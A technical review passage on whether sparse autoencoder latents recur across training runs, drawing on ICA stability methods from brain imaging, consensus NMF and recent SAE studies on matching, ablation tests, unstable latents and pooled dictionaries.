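But two trained dictionaries can be more similar than random ones without having found the same latents. Both runs learn from activations that vary much more in some directions than in others, so their decoder vectors favour the same directions. If the vectors effectively used only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16. Latents also come in families with similar decoder vectors. A dictionary might contain dozens of latents for different numbers, for example, and the latent for "seven" in one run could be wrongly matched to the latent for "eight" in another.

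A stricter comparison has to preserve this structure while removing whatever the SAEs are supposed to have learned. One option is to check whether a latent is closer to its match in the other run than to its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. Another is to train SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply.

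Comparing against random dictionaries is still a useful minimum test, because some SAEs fail even that. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score that random dictionaries get. When compute was limited and training used a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training increased decoder agreement, but measures based on activations and on the latents' effects improved more slowly. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off could therefore cluster latents that have hardly begun to converge.

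Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, saw the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the training data (epochs), but the average best-match cosine similarity between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Liu also gives a more exact version of the chance-level formula above, which came within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

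Liu reports agreement as a multiple of chance, which was 2.44 for the arithmetic model and between 4.3 and 4.7 for one layer of Pythia-410M. The larger multiple does not mean better matches, because the chance level differs between the models. The arithmetic model has 128 dimensions and a cosine of 0.73, which puts chance at 0.73 / 2.44 = 0.30, so perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. Chance is much lower in Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. For a dictionary of several thousand latents, 4.5 times chance there corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5. Studies should therefore report both the cosine and the chance level.

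High agreement can also be temporary. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, the average cosine similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later dropped below that of SAEs trained without resets. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made the resets look very effective.

### Tests from brain imaging

Brain researchers faced the problem of choosing a threshold long before SAEs existed. *Ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility (RAICAR)* (Yang, LaConte and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method that reruns ICA, matches components across runs and ranks them by how well they recur. Like ICASSO, RAICAR begins with the absolute correlations between all components from all runs. It then groups the components by their strongest correlations, allowing only one component per run in each group, even if a run contains several similar ones.

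*The human vestibular cortex*, a study of the brain areas involved in balance, ran ICA 30 times and used RAICAR's default cut-off, a correlation of 0.5. For each group, it averaged only the components from runs with at least one correlation above the cut-off.

*A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) argues that such cut-offs are arbitrary. It also shows that no single cut-off suits every analysis, because components agree much less across different people than across repeated runs on one person's data. Its version of RAICAR simulates the reproducibility scores that would occur if no component recurred, and uses them to give each component a p-value. The same objection applies to the 0.7 threshold for SAEs, because researchers use that threshold across different models, widths and dimensions.

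Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, test whether components from different people, or from different recordings of one person, are more similar than expected by chance. They calculate the p-values from a formula. Under the null hypothesis, either ICA failed and returned a random rotation of the true components, or the people have nothing in common.

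The test estimates how much accidental similarity to expect from the data themselves:

effective dimension ñ = 1 / (average squared similarity over all pairs of components from different people)

For random directions in n dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/n, so ñ equals n. Brain maps are smooth because neighbouring points tend to be active together. This makes large accidental similarities more common, which raises the average in the formula and lowers ñ. Under the null hypothesis, the squared similarity of a pair approximately follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (ñ − 1)/2, which gives the p-value.

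Hyvärinen and Ramkumar control two error rates. When starting clusters, they limit the probability of creating even one false cluster in the whole analysis, usually to 5%, by dividing the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). When adding components to an existing cluster, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of added components that don't belong. The first limit is stricter because reporting a component that does not exist is a worse mistake than adding one wrong member to a real cluster.

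They checked these limits in simulations of 12 people with 40 components each, in which half of the people shared half of their components. With both limits set to 10%, the probability of a false cluster was around 10% or less in most cases, but rose to 15% when the noise contained more extreme values than Gaussian noise. The false discovery rate was always clearly below 10%.

In real brain scans of ten people, with 48 components each, the test with complete linkage placed 149 of the 480 components in 36 clusters at the 5% level. Single linkage, which needs only one significant similarity to add a component to a cluster, placed 173 components in 25 clusters, but some of these clusters were quite mixed.

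Part of this carries over to SAEs. A researcher could estimate ñ from the decoder cosines between two runs. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, true matches would make up only about one in 16,384 pairs, so they would have little influence on the average. For each component, the test also stores only its strongest similarity to any component from each other person. This nearest-neighbour rule saves a great deal of memory.

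The test's assumptions fit SAEs less well. It assumes that one person's components are uncorrelated with one another, as FastICA makes them. In *Code for Testing Independent Components*, Hyvärinen (2011) warns against combining an earlier version of the test with ICASSO, presumably because centrotypes from different runs can be correlated. The vectors of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular either. Families of similar latents would also produce more high similarities than the beta distribution predicts, much like the extreme noise that raised the error rate in the simulations.

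A statistically significant match may still be a poor one. Two runs with 16,384 latents each give 268 million pairs. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of about 0.23 would be significant at the 5% level even after a Bonferroni correction for all of those pairs, but two latents with that cosine have very little in common. A significance test can rule out accidental similarity, but it doesn't show whether one latent can stand in for another, which is what a consensus procedure requires.

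### Removing matched latents

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing latents and comparing the consequences. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into one vector for each small patch. Removing, or ablating, a latent means subtracting what it adds to every vector at one layer, then running the rest of the model. Li did this for a latent from one SAE, and separately for its match in another, and compared the two changes in the model's output:

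error = ‖change from the match − change from the original‖² / ‖change from the original‖²

Both squared lengths are sums over all the vectors and images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the match changes the output in exactly the same direction but only half as much.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched them to latents in the other four by applying the Hungarian algorithm to the decoder vectors, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The last column of the table shows how many of the 640 sampled latents in each setting had matches that passed in all four other SAEs.

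| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of 512 (41%) in DINOv2's layer 6. The result depends somewhat on Li's chosen limit of 0.25. At this layer, 16% of all pairs would pass with a limit of 0.5, and 7.5% would pass with a limit of 0.1.

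Judging by Li's controls, the test is hard to pass by accident. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, or when Li shuffled the matches between the trained SAEs. In two of the settings, Li also ran a kind of control that a comparison with random directions lacks, training SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed.

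In another check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among its latents while leaving the decoder vectors in place. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the matched latents fired on different parts of the images.

Li's formula for the error at the layer itself, before the rest of the model runs, shows what else has to agree:

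layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the codes, and r is the size of the match's code relative to the original's. The error is 0 only if all three equal 1. For given c and ρ, it is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire on exactly the same patches. For an error of 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87.

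The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low to guarantee that matched latents are interchangeable. Li used a separate setting to find the cosine thresholds that best predicted a pass, which were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. This rule misclassified 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, mostly by rejecting pairs that passed.

Splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried to replace a latent with up to eight latents from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them, but only slightly more replacements passed. In DINOv2's layer 11, for example, the number that passed rose from 1,790 with single matches to 1,795 with small groups and 1,852 with weighted sums. If the other SAE had just split a latent into a few pieces, adding the pieces should have worked more often.

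These SAEs are small and come from vision models, so the pass rates may not hold for language models with far larger dictionaries. The method does not depend on the type of model, and researchers can avoid most of its computation by predicting a pass whenever the layer error is at most 0.25, which requires running the model only up to that layer. This rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. Li added it after seeing the first results, but it again beat the cosine rule on new images and on newly sampled latents. Like ICASSO, the rule compares what components do on real data, and it also accounts for the direction each latent adds.

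It can still miss differences that arise later in the model. One pair in DINOv2's layer 11 had a layer error of 0.18, well within the limit, but an output error of 0.45. The pair failed again on a third set of images that Li had not used before.

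## What it means when a latent does not recur

Consensus NMF discards components that appear in few runs, because they tend to be noise or split and merged versions of real gene expression programs. An SAE latent without a match in other runs may be a similar mistake, but it may also have needed more training, or belong to one of several equally good ways to divide a region of activation space that every run finds. A filter based on recurrence removes the latent in all three cases.

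### Components that are stable only as a group

In *A resampling approach to estimate the stability of one-dimensional or multidimensional independent components*, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues (2002) looked for stable groups of components as well as stable single ones. A group can be stable even when its members are not, as with the round Gaussian cloud. ICA finds different axes in the cloud on every run, but if the cloud is part of a larger recording, ICA can separate its plane from the rest of the recording each time.

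The algorithm comes from *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, by Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues. It runs ICA once and then draws bootstrap samples from the separated signals, not from the raw measurements. Since the signals are already separate, running ICA on such a sample should rotate them only slightly. The rotation breaks down into one angle αᵢⱼ for each pair of components, and the uncertainty of component i is

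Uᵢ = the largest variance of αᵢⱼ over all other components j

If α₁₂ varies widely from sample to sample while α₁₃ and α₂₃ hardly change, components 1 and 2 are unreliable individually but span a reliable plane.

Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, disturbed the separated signals with Gaussian noise instead of resampling them. The noise replaced about 15% of each signal's variance. After rerunning ICA many times, they calculated how strongly each pair of original components j and k mixed:

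Sⱼₖ = average over repetitions of Σᵢ |uᵢⱼ| · |uᵢₖ|

Here uᵢⱼ is the cosine between new component i and original component j. If two components only rotate by an angle θ within their plane, the sum equals |sin 2θ|. It is 0 when they do not move and averages 0.64 when every angle is equally likely.

They tested this on a mixture of speech, music, a sine wave, a cosine wave, uniform noise and two channels of Gaussian noise. JADE, which looks for non-Gaussian signals as FastICA does, found five groups: speech, music and uniform noise each alone, the two Gaussian channels together, and the sine and cosine together. A sine plotted against a cosine traces a circle, which has no preferred axes either. A second algorithm, TDSEP, uses only correlations over time, and it could not distinguish the uniform noise from the Gaussian noise. The groups therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the data.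 Two of the algorithms gave similar reliability scores but different groups, so the groups also contain information that the scores lack.

A real source can recur under one algorithm but not another. Meinecke and colleagues analysed a 30-minute brain recording during which music alternated with silence every 30 seconds. None of the 23 components that JADE extracted was reliable. TDSEP found three reliable components, which Meinecke and colleagues explained as a slow drift of the equipment, a measurement artifact, and a signal that followed the music with a correlation of 0.7. The highest correlation between any JADE component and the music was about 0.3.

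Harmeling (2004), in *Independent component analysis and beyond*, says that directions that vary a lot were probably chosen by chance, and warns that an expert who examines hundreds of them will find accidental matches with the experiment. This is a good reason not to interpret such a direction on its own, but it doesn't justify discarding the group the direction belongs to.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

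Gerasimov and colleagues looked for similar groups among the latents of their GPT-2 SAEs. They first asked how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy, using the effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend in each perpendicular direction, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.75. For sets of equal size, the results as a share of the 768 dimensions were:

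| Reappearance probability | Effective rank / 768 | Approximate number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.65 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.80 | 617 |

They then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the unstable latents in another run these directions capture:

captured share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

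The matrix X holds the second run's unstable decoder vectors, and P projects onto the first run's r main directions. The share of X that P captures was close to the share captured by the second run's own main directions. From this and the lower effective rank, Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs find the same lower-dimensional region but different directions inside it.

A region of this size could easily produce unmatched latents. If two runs each scattered 1,300 latents at random through the same 500 dimensions, the chance-level formula would put a latent's best match at a cosine of about 0.17, far below 0.7, so practically none of the latents would recur. But because the region spans 500 of the 768 dimensions, a random vector would have on average 65% of its squared length in it, so chance alone could explain much of a high captured share. It would help to know how much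 the first run's stable latents capture of the second run's unstable ones. If they capture about as much as the first run's unstable latents do, the region is not specific to unstable latents.

In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder vectors alone and applied it to other runs. Its F₁ score was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how they defined unstable, and was nearly the same on a new run as on the original. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents from different runs therefore point in similar general directions, even though hardly any of them match individually.

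Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data to check that a shared subspace can make latents unstable. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, and each point was the sum of eight features. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

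Free choice of directions cannot fully explain that number. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent matches anything within about 46° of it, which covers a quarter of all directions in a plane. If each run had spread 20 latents through the plane, nearly every one would have had a match by chance. A single latent pointing at random would have a match probability of 0.25, so the runs probably placed few latents in the plane, or placed latents that pointed partly out of it. The test still confirms that features crowded into a small subspace can fail to recur even when all of them are real.

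In this artificial setting, Gerasimov and colleagues could even recover some of the lost features. They selected data points for which exactly one unstable latent ĝ was active and calculated

x − x̂ + ĝ

If the SAE has represented all the ordinary features in the point correctly, the remainder is the true feature from the plane. Clustering these remainders with k-means and using the cluster centres as decoder vectors brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method is not yet a practical repair, because it requires knowing how many features the plane contains, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors did not improve explained variance.

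### Concepts that are not single directions

Real concepts may need several dimensions too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, and the days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually, so the model appears to use this geometry.

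An SAE can represent such a curve with a small group of latents that span its whole subspace, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two approaches. They suggest that runs may disagree because several sets of latents can represent the same curve equally well.

For example, one run might cover a circle with three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both runs reconstruct the circle exactly, because any point on it is a sum of the two neighbouring latents with non-negative codes. But each latent is 60° from the nearest latents in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. A recurrence filter would delete all six latents, even though both sets span the same plane.

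With four evenly spaced latents per run, the nearest counterpart is never more than 45° away, so every latent passes the 0.7 threshold. A simple loop in a plane is therefore unlikely to cause many failures at that threshold. Higher-dimensional surfaces allow much more disagreement between runs, and so would a stricter threshold.

A consensus procedure could compare groups instead of single latents, but it would first have to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude one another. On synthetic data, the groups it found matched the true curves and surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity between decoder vectors may not be enough to identify a group, yet most matching methods for SAEs use only that similarity. In real SAEs, many latents respond to parts of several concepts, so they consider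 this kind of grouping unreliable, though the best method available.

### Training that stops too early

Some latents fail to recur because they are undertrained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Like Paulo and Belrose, they matched encoder rows and decoder vectors separately. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the table shows how often both matchings picked the same reference latent, and how often both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7.

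| Training tokens | ReLU, same latent | ReLU, cosines above 0.7 | BatchTopK, same latent | BatchTopK, cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

After 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had an identifiable counterpart in the reference, but almost none pointed in nearly the same direction as a reference latent. Reconstruction was close to the reference early on, so it gave little indication of this difference. Counterparts could also differ in meaning. In one moderately similar pair, the short run's latent was explained in terms of medical topics, and the reference latent in terms of mathematical expressions and code.

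These percentages may overstate agreement for the short runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Different starting weights would presumably reduce the agreement. It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from more data or more training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that all budgets had the same number of steps and that training used each activation once, but together these statements are hard to reconcile with a fixed batch size.

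In Liu's SAEs on one layer of Pythia-410M, runs seemed to stop agreeing beyond a certain width, but this was an effect of short training. The difference between widths disappeared once the SAEs were trained for long enough. Short training might also explain why the share of unstable latents at layer 7 jumped from 10% to 47% when Gerasimov and colleagues doubled the width of their Pythia-160M SAEs to 65,536, but they did not test this by training those SAEs for longer.

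As training length in the main GPT-2 setting increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising slowly at the end. Longer training therefore turns some partly recurrent latents into stable ones, but more than a thousand latents per SAE remain unstable, and there is little sign of that number falling further.

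Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that makes it less surprising that some latents do not recur. An SAE trained on part of the data will approach the same latents as one trained on all of it if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and all best solutions contain the same latents up to order. More data brings the measured loss closer to the true loss, but it does not rule out several equally good dictionaries or prevent the optimizer from stopping at a worse one.

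In some settings, most latents are unstable throughout training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, three runs per setting, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, and 56% with 128. With 256 active, only 3% were stable, and the share had been close to zero at every earlier checkpoint. Most latents in that setting never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

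A possible reason comes from the theory of sparse codes. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so any set of more than 512 decoder vectors is linearly dependent. Two codes with 256 active latents each can together involve 512 different decoder vectors. With 256 active latents, the SAE is therefore at the limit beyond which a sparse code cannot be unique.

### Crowded latents recur more often

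Lim and colleagues found that latents surrounded by similar latents recurred more often than isolated ones. They measured this crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to recur less often, since another run could divide the same crowded area differently.

Crowding was one of six statistics calculated from a single run to predict which latents would be stable. Each statistic was judged by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stable latent higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

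| Statistic from a single run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All six together | 0.869 |
| Crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is removed, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 |
| Average activation when it fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 |
| How often it fires | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |

The test was easier than sorting a whole dictionary, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs or fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. The predictions carried over well to other Pythia models. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.831 of one trained on Pythia-410M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, but did worse than chance without rescaling. A classifier fitted early in training, at 50 million tokens,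 also did poorly at a billion, scoring 0.697.

Crowding and the stability label are both computed from decoder cosines, so a crowded latent might have more chances to match a wrong neighbour. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Stable latents and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Activations agreed most for the most crowded latents. When they rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded areas but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted stability.

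One explanation they suggest is that crowded areas hold important concepts that every run has to represent in detail, while isolated latents arise by chance from the starting weights. The second part is geometrically plausible. A random direction in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the nearest of 8,192 others, so a latent that training had barely moved would be isolated and unique to its run. Crowding might then partly measure how far training has moved a latent.

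A latent can be isolated and still share a smaller subspace with other unstable latents, because 1,300 vectors can spread out in 500 dimensions without any two being close. The shared subspace may explain why some latents fail to match, but it doesn't explain the matches, which the activation test showed are mostly genuine counterparts rather than arbitrary neighbours from the same subspace.

### What a filter would discard

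To find out what unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues masked stable and unstable latents in separate tests by setting their activations to zero. They measured the effect on the reconstruction and on how well the rest of GPT-2 predicted the next token from it. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one, which removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Masking the unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on prediction, while masking the stable ones did substantially more damage to both.

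Unstable latents also tend to respond to different things than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each latent, then counted certain words in the explanations that predicted the latent's activity reasonably well.

| Reappearance probability | Number of explanations | "substring" | "starting" | "phrase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,020 | 39% | 28% | 4% |
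| 5% to 10% | 220 | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| 90% to 95% | 1,053 | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| 95% or more | 6,547 | 11% | 5% | 32% |

A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to". GPT-5, shown only the latents' explanations, correctly classified 88% of a balanced test set as stable or unstable. But the contrast is mainly with latents that almost never recur. Latents found in 5% to 10% of runs already have far fewer explanations about letters and far more about phrases.

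Several of the unstable latents combine unrelated strings, such as words beginning with "Alfred", "styl", "transc" or "University", and there is no reason to expect another run to group the same four. If many unstable latents are arbitrary combinations like this, the same strings may be present in every run but divided differently among the latents. A filter would then remove the combinations without removing anything a researcher would want to name. Nobody has checked this by tracing individual strings from run to run.

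A latent can have a good explanation and still not recur. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high explanation scores, although few of their latents recur. Researchers with a single SAE therefore need a second run to check whether its latents recur, however clear the explanations are.

### Rare latents that may matter

A latent with a small average effect on the loss can have a large effect on a few tokens. If a latent fires once in 10,000 tokens and removing it raises the loss by 1 on each token where it fires, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. The latent could still be the only one that responds to a particular disease or chemical, and discarding it would lose that information, just as rare cell types are lost in consensus NMF.

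Rarity alone does not explain the results, though. The unstable group in the masking test had more activations than the stable group, yet masking it had less effect, so the average unstable latent also contributes less per activation. Lim and colleagues' second-best predictor supports this for individual latents, because it measures the increase in error only on tokens where the latent is active. Its AUROC of 0.802 presumably means that in about four out of five pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one contributes more per activation.

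In the fifth pair, the reverse is true. Averages over randomly chosen groups cannot reveal such cases. Suppose that 13 of 1,300 unstable latents each had ten times the effect of a typical stable latent and the rest had none. The average would be a tenth of the stable latents' average, and masking a random sample would look harmless. Some less stable latents may also be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE from frequently recurring latents and trained it a little further, some of the latents moved to directions with a lower reappearance probability. Training probably would not have moved them there if those directions did not help reconstruction.

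Filtering by stability may also remove fewer rare latents than the comparison with cell types suggests. Lim and colleagues found that how often a latent fires predicted its stability only weakly in Pythia-70M (0.610) and not at all in GPT-2 (0.494), although Song and colleagues had found better agreement for frequently active latents. But Lim and colleagues' figures exclude latents that fire less than about once in 13,000 tokens, and the objection is most serious for those latents.

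To settle this, researchers would have to remove unstable latents one at a time and measure the effect only where each one fires, on text chosen to contain rare subjects. Until someone does, moving unmatched latents to a separate list is safer than having a consensus procedure delete them. ICASSO similarly keeps scattered estimates on its map.

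## Building one dictionary from many sparse autoencoder runs

To turn a list of recurrent latents into a usable dictionary, a researcher has to choose one vector for each group of matching latents and find a way to calculate how active each vector is on a new input. ICASSO gets the activity from its unmixing rows, and consensus NMF gets it from a refit. For SAEs, calculating the activity is harder than choosing the vectors.

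### Joining whole dictionaries

The simplest way to combine runs is to keep everything. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and averaged the reconstructions. With J runs, leaving out the offsets, this gives

x̂ = (1/J) · (D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_J z_J)

Averaging the reconstructions from J SAEs gives the same result as a single large SAE that joins all J dictionaries and divides each run's codes by J. Nothing needs refitting, because every latent keeps its own encoder row and stays with the rest of its original dictionary. Averaging also cancels some of the errors that differ between runs. On Gemma 2 2B, eight SAEs together explained 97.4% of the variance, compared with 92.0% for one.

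The joined dictionary is not a consensus, because a latent that all eight runs find appears eight times and a latent that only one run finds stays in. The duplicates make it harder to remove a concept. Targeted probe perturbation, a standard test of this, removes the latents most relevant to one class of text and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Joining eight SAEs reduced the score from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia-160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma, probably because removing one copy of a latent leaves up to seven others in place.

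The harm was less consistent in a related test, which removes 20 gender-related latents to correct a biased classifier of people's professions. The joined dictionary did worse than a single SAE on Pythia-70M but better on Pythia-160M. It also did better at detecting a concept from one latent, on all four data sets for both Pythia-160M and Gemma. Duplicates do no damage in that task, and the best latent is chosen from eight times as many candidates.

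Gadgil and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each new SAE trains on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. This avoids most duplicates, but the later SAEs do not repeat the first run, so they cannot be used to show which latents recur across repeated runs.

### A pool without duplicates

Gerasimov and colleagues remove the duplicates and then select by recurrence, which makes their pooled dictionary the closest SAE counterpart to ICASSO and consensus NMF. They built it for layer 7 of GPT-2, from TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents that had each trained on a billion tokens. The procedure has four steps:

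1. Go through all latents of all runs in order, starting with an empty pool. Add a latent's decoder vector only if its cosine similarity to every vector already in the pool is below 0.7.
2. Estimate the reappearance probability of each vector in the pool from the same runs.
3. Select the 16,384 vectors with the highest estimates.
4. Start a new SAE from these vectors and train it on about 2 million tokens.

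For comparison, they also built one dictionary from the 16,384 least recurrent vectors and one from a random draw.

| | ICASSO | Consensus NMF | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Correlation of signals, ignoring sign | Distance between scaled components | Cosine of decoder vectors, keeping sign |
| Grouping | Average linkage | K-means | Comparison with the pool so far |
| Rare components | Stay visible on the map | Removed before clustering | Ranked last after grouping |
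| Representative | Most central member | Median | First member |
| Number of components | Chosen by the user | Same as in one run | Same as in one run |
| Activity on each data point | From the unmixing row | Refit with the components fixed | From an encoder, after further training |

Consensus NMF fixes the recurrence threshold and keeps however many components pass it, whereas the pooled dictionary has a fixed size, so its threshold depends on how many recurrent latents there are. Only about half of a run's latents are stable in this setting. Later runs add few stable ones, because a latent that appears in at least 95% of runs is almost always in the first, so the remaining places go to latents that recur less reliably. In Gerasimov and colleagues' example, the dictionary included latents with a reappearance probability as low as about 0.3, which happens to be close to the 30% cut-off in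 consensus NMF. A narrower dictionary could have a much higher threshold.

Keeping the first member of each group gives the first run a special role. Every recurrent latent in that run enters the pool unchanged, unless it nearly duplicates another from the same run, and copies from later runs drop out. The average reappearance probability of about 0.75 allows a rough lower limit on how many of the selected vectors this concerns. If a share m of the first run's latents had a probability below 0.3, the average could be at most

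0.3m + 1 · (1 − m)

For this to reach 0.75, m can be at most 0.36. At least 64% of the first run's latents, about 10,500, would then pass a cut-off of 0.3. Before tuning, the pooled dictionary therefore consists mostly of the first run's latents, with latents from other runs replacing those that did not recur.

The first copy is also less accurate than an average could be. Suppose that each run finds the true vector plus an error, and that the errors are perpendicular to the true vector and to one another. If two copies have a cosine similarity of s, the average of R copies has a similarity to the true vector of

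√(s / (s + (1 − s)/R))

With s = 0.8, a single copy scores 0.89 and the average of ten scores 0.99. Real runs share their training data and probably some of their errors, so averaging them would help less. A mean would suit SAEs better than the median used in consensus NMF, because the median treats each coordinate separately. That makes sense when each coordinate is a gene, but a single coordinate of an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own.

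### The order of the runs

The pool can also depend on which run comes first. For example, suppose three vectors lie in a plane, with a at 0°, b at 40° and c at 80°. The cosine similarity between b and each of the others is 0.77, which is above the threshold, but between a and c it is 0.17.

| Order | Decisions | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Keep a, drop b because it matches a, keep c | a and c |
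| c, b, a | Keep c, drop b because it matches c, keep a | a and c |
| b, a, c | Keep b, drop a and c because both match b | b |

Suppose some runs represent a topic with one broad latent, b, while others split it into a and c. The pool contains one latent if the first run has b, and two if the first run has a and c. Reappearance probabilities do not help to choose between these descriptions, because every run contains either b or both a and c, so all three vectors have a match in every run.

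ICASSO's average linkage gives the same clusters whatever the order of the runs, apart from ties. K-means can give different clusters from different starting centres, but an analyst can try many starting points and keep the tightest result. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report how changing the order of the runs affects their results. Repeating the pooling with the runs shuffled would show how much the order matters, without training new source SAEs.

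### How well the pooled dictionary works

After tuning, the dictionary of most recurrent latents explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE given the same extra training. The dictionary of least recurrent latents explained much less, and was even worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. Latents that appear in hardly any run are evidently a poor starting point for reconstructing activations.

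However, the random draw also came close to the standard SAE in explained variance. Selecting recurrent latents therefore loses little of it, but this is only weak evidence that the selection was good, and the argument for the selection depends on stability.

The share of unstable latents in the selection fell as Gerasimov and colleagues added source runs, and a modest number of runs was enough for stable latents to dominate. Two runs would achieve little. About a quarter of each run's latents have no match in the other run, so the pool would contain roughly 12,300 shared latents and 8,200 that appear only once. Selecting 16,384 latents would take all the shared ones and half of the rest, and the two runs provide no basis for choosing the better half. If ties go to the latent that entered the pool first, the selection would just reproduce the first run.

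Four runs are enough to distinguish latents that almost always reappear from those that rarely do. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 has a 99% chance of having a match in at least two of the other three runs, compared with less than 1% for a latent with a probability of 0.05.

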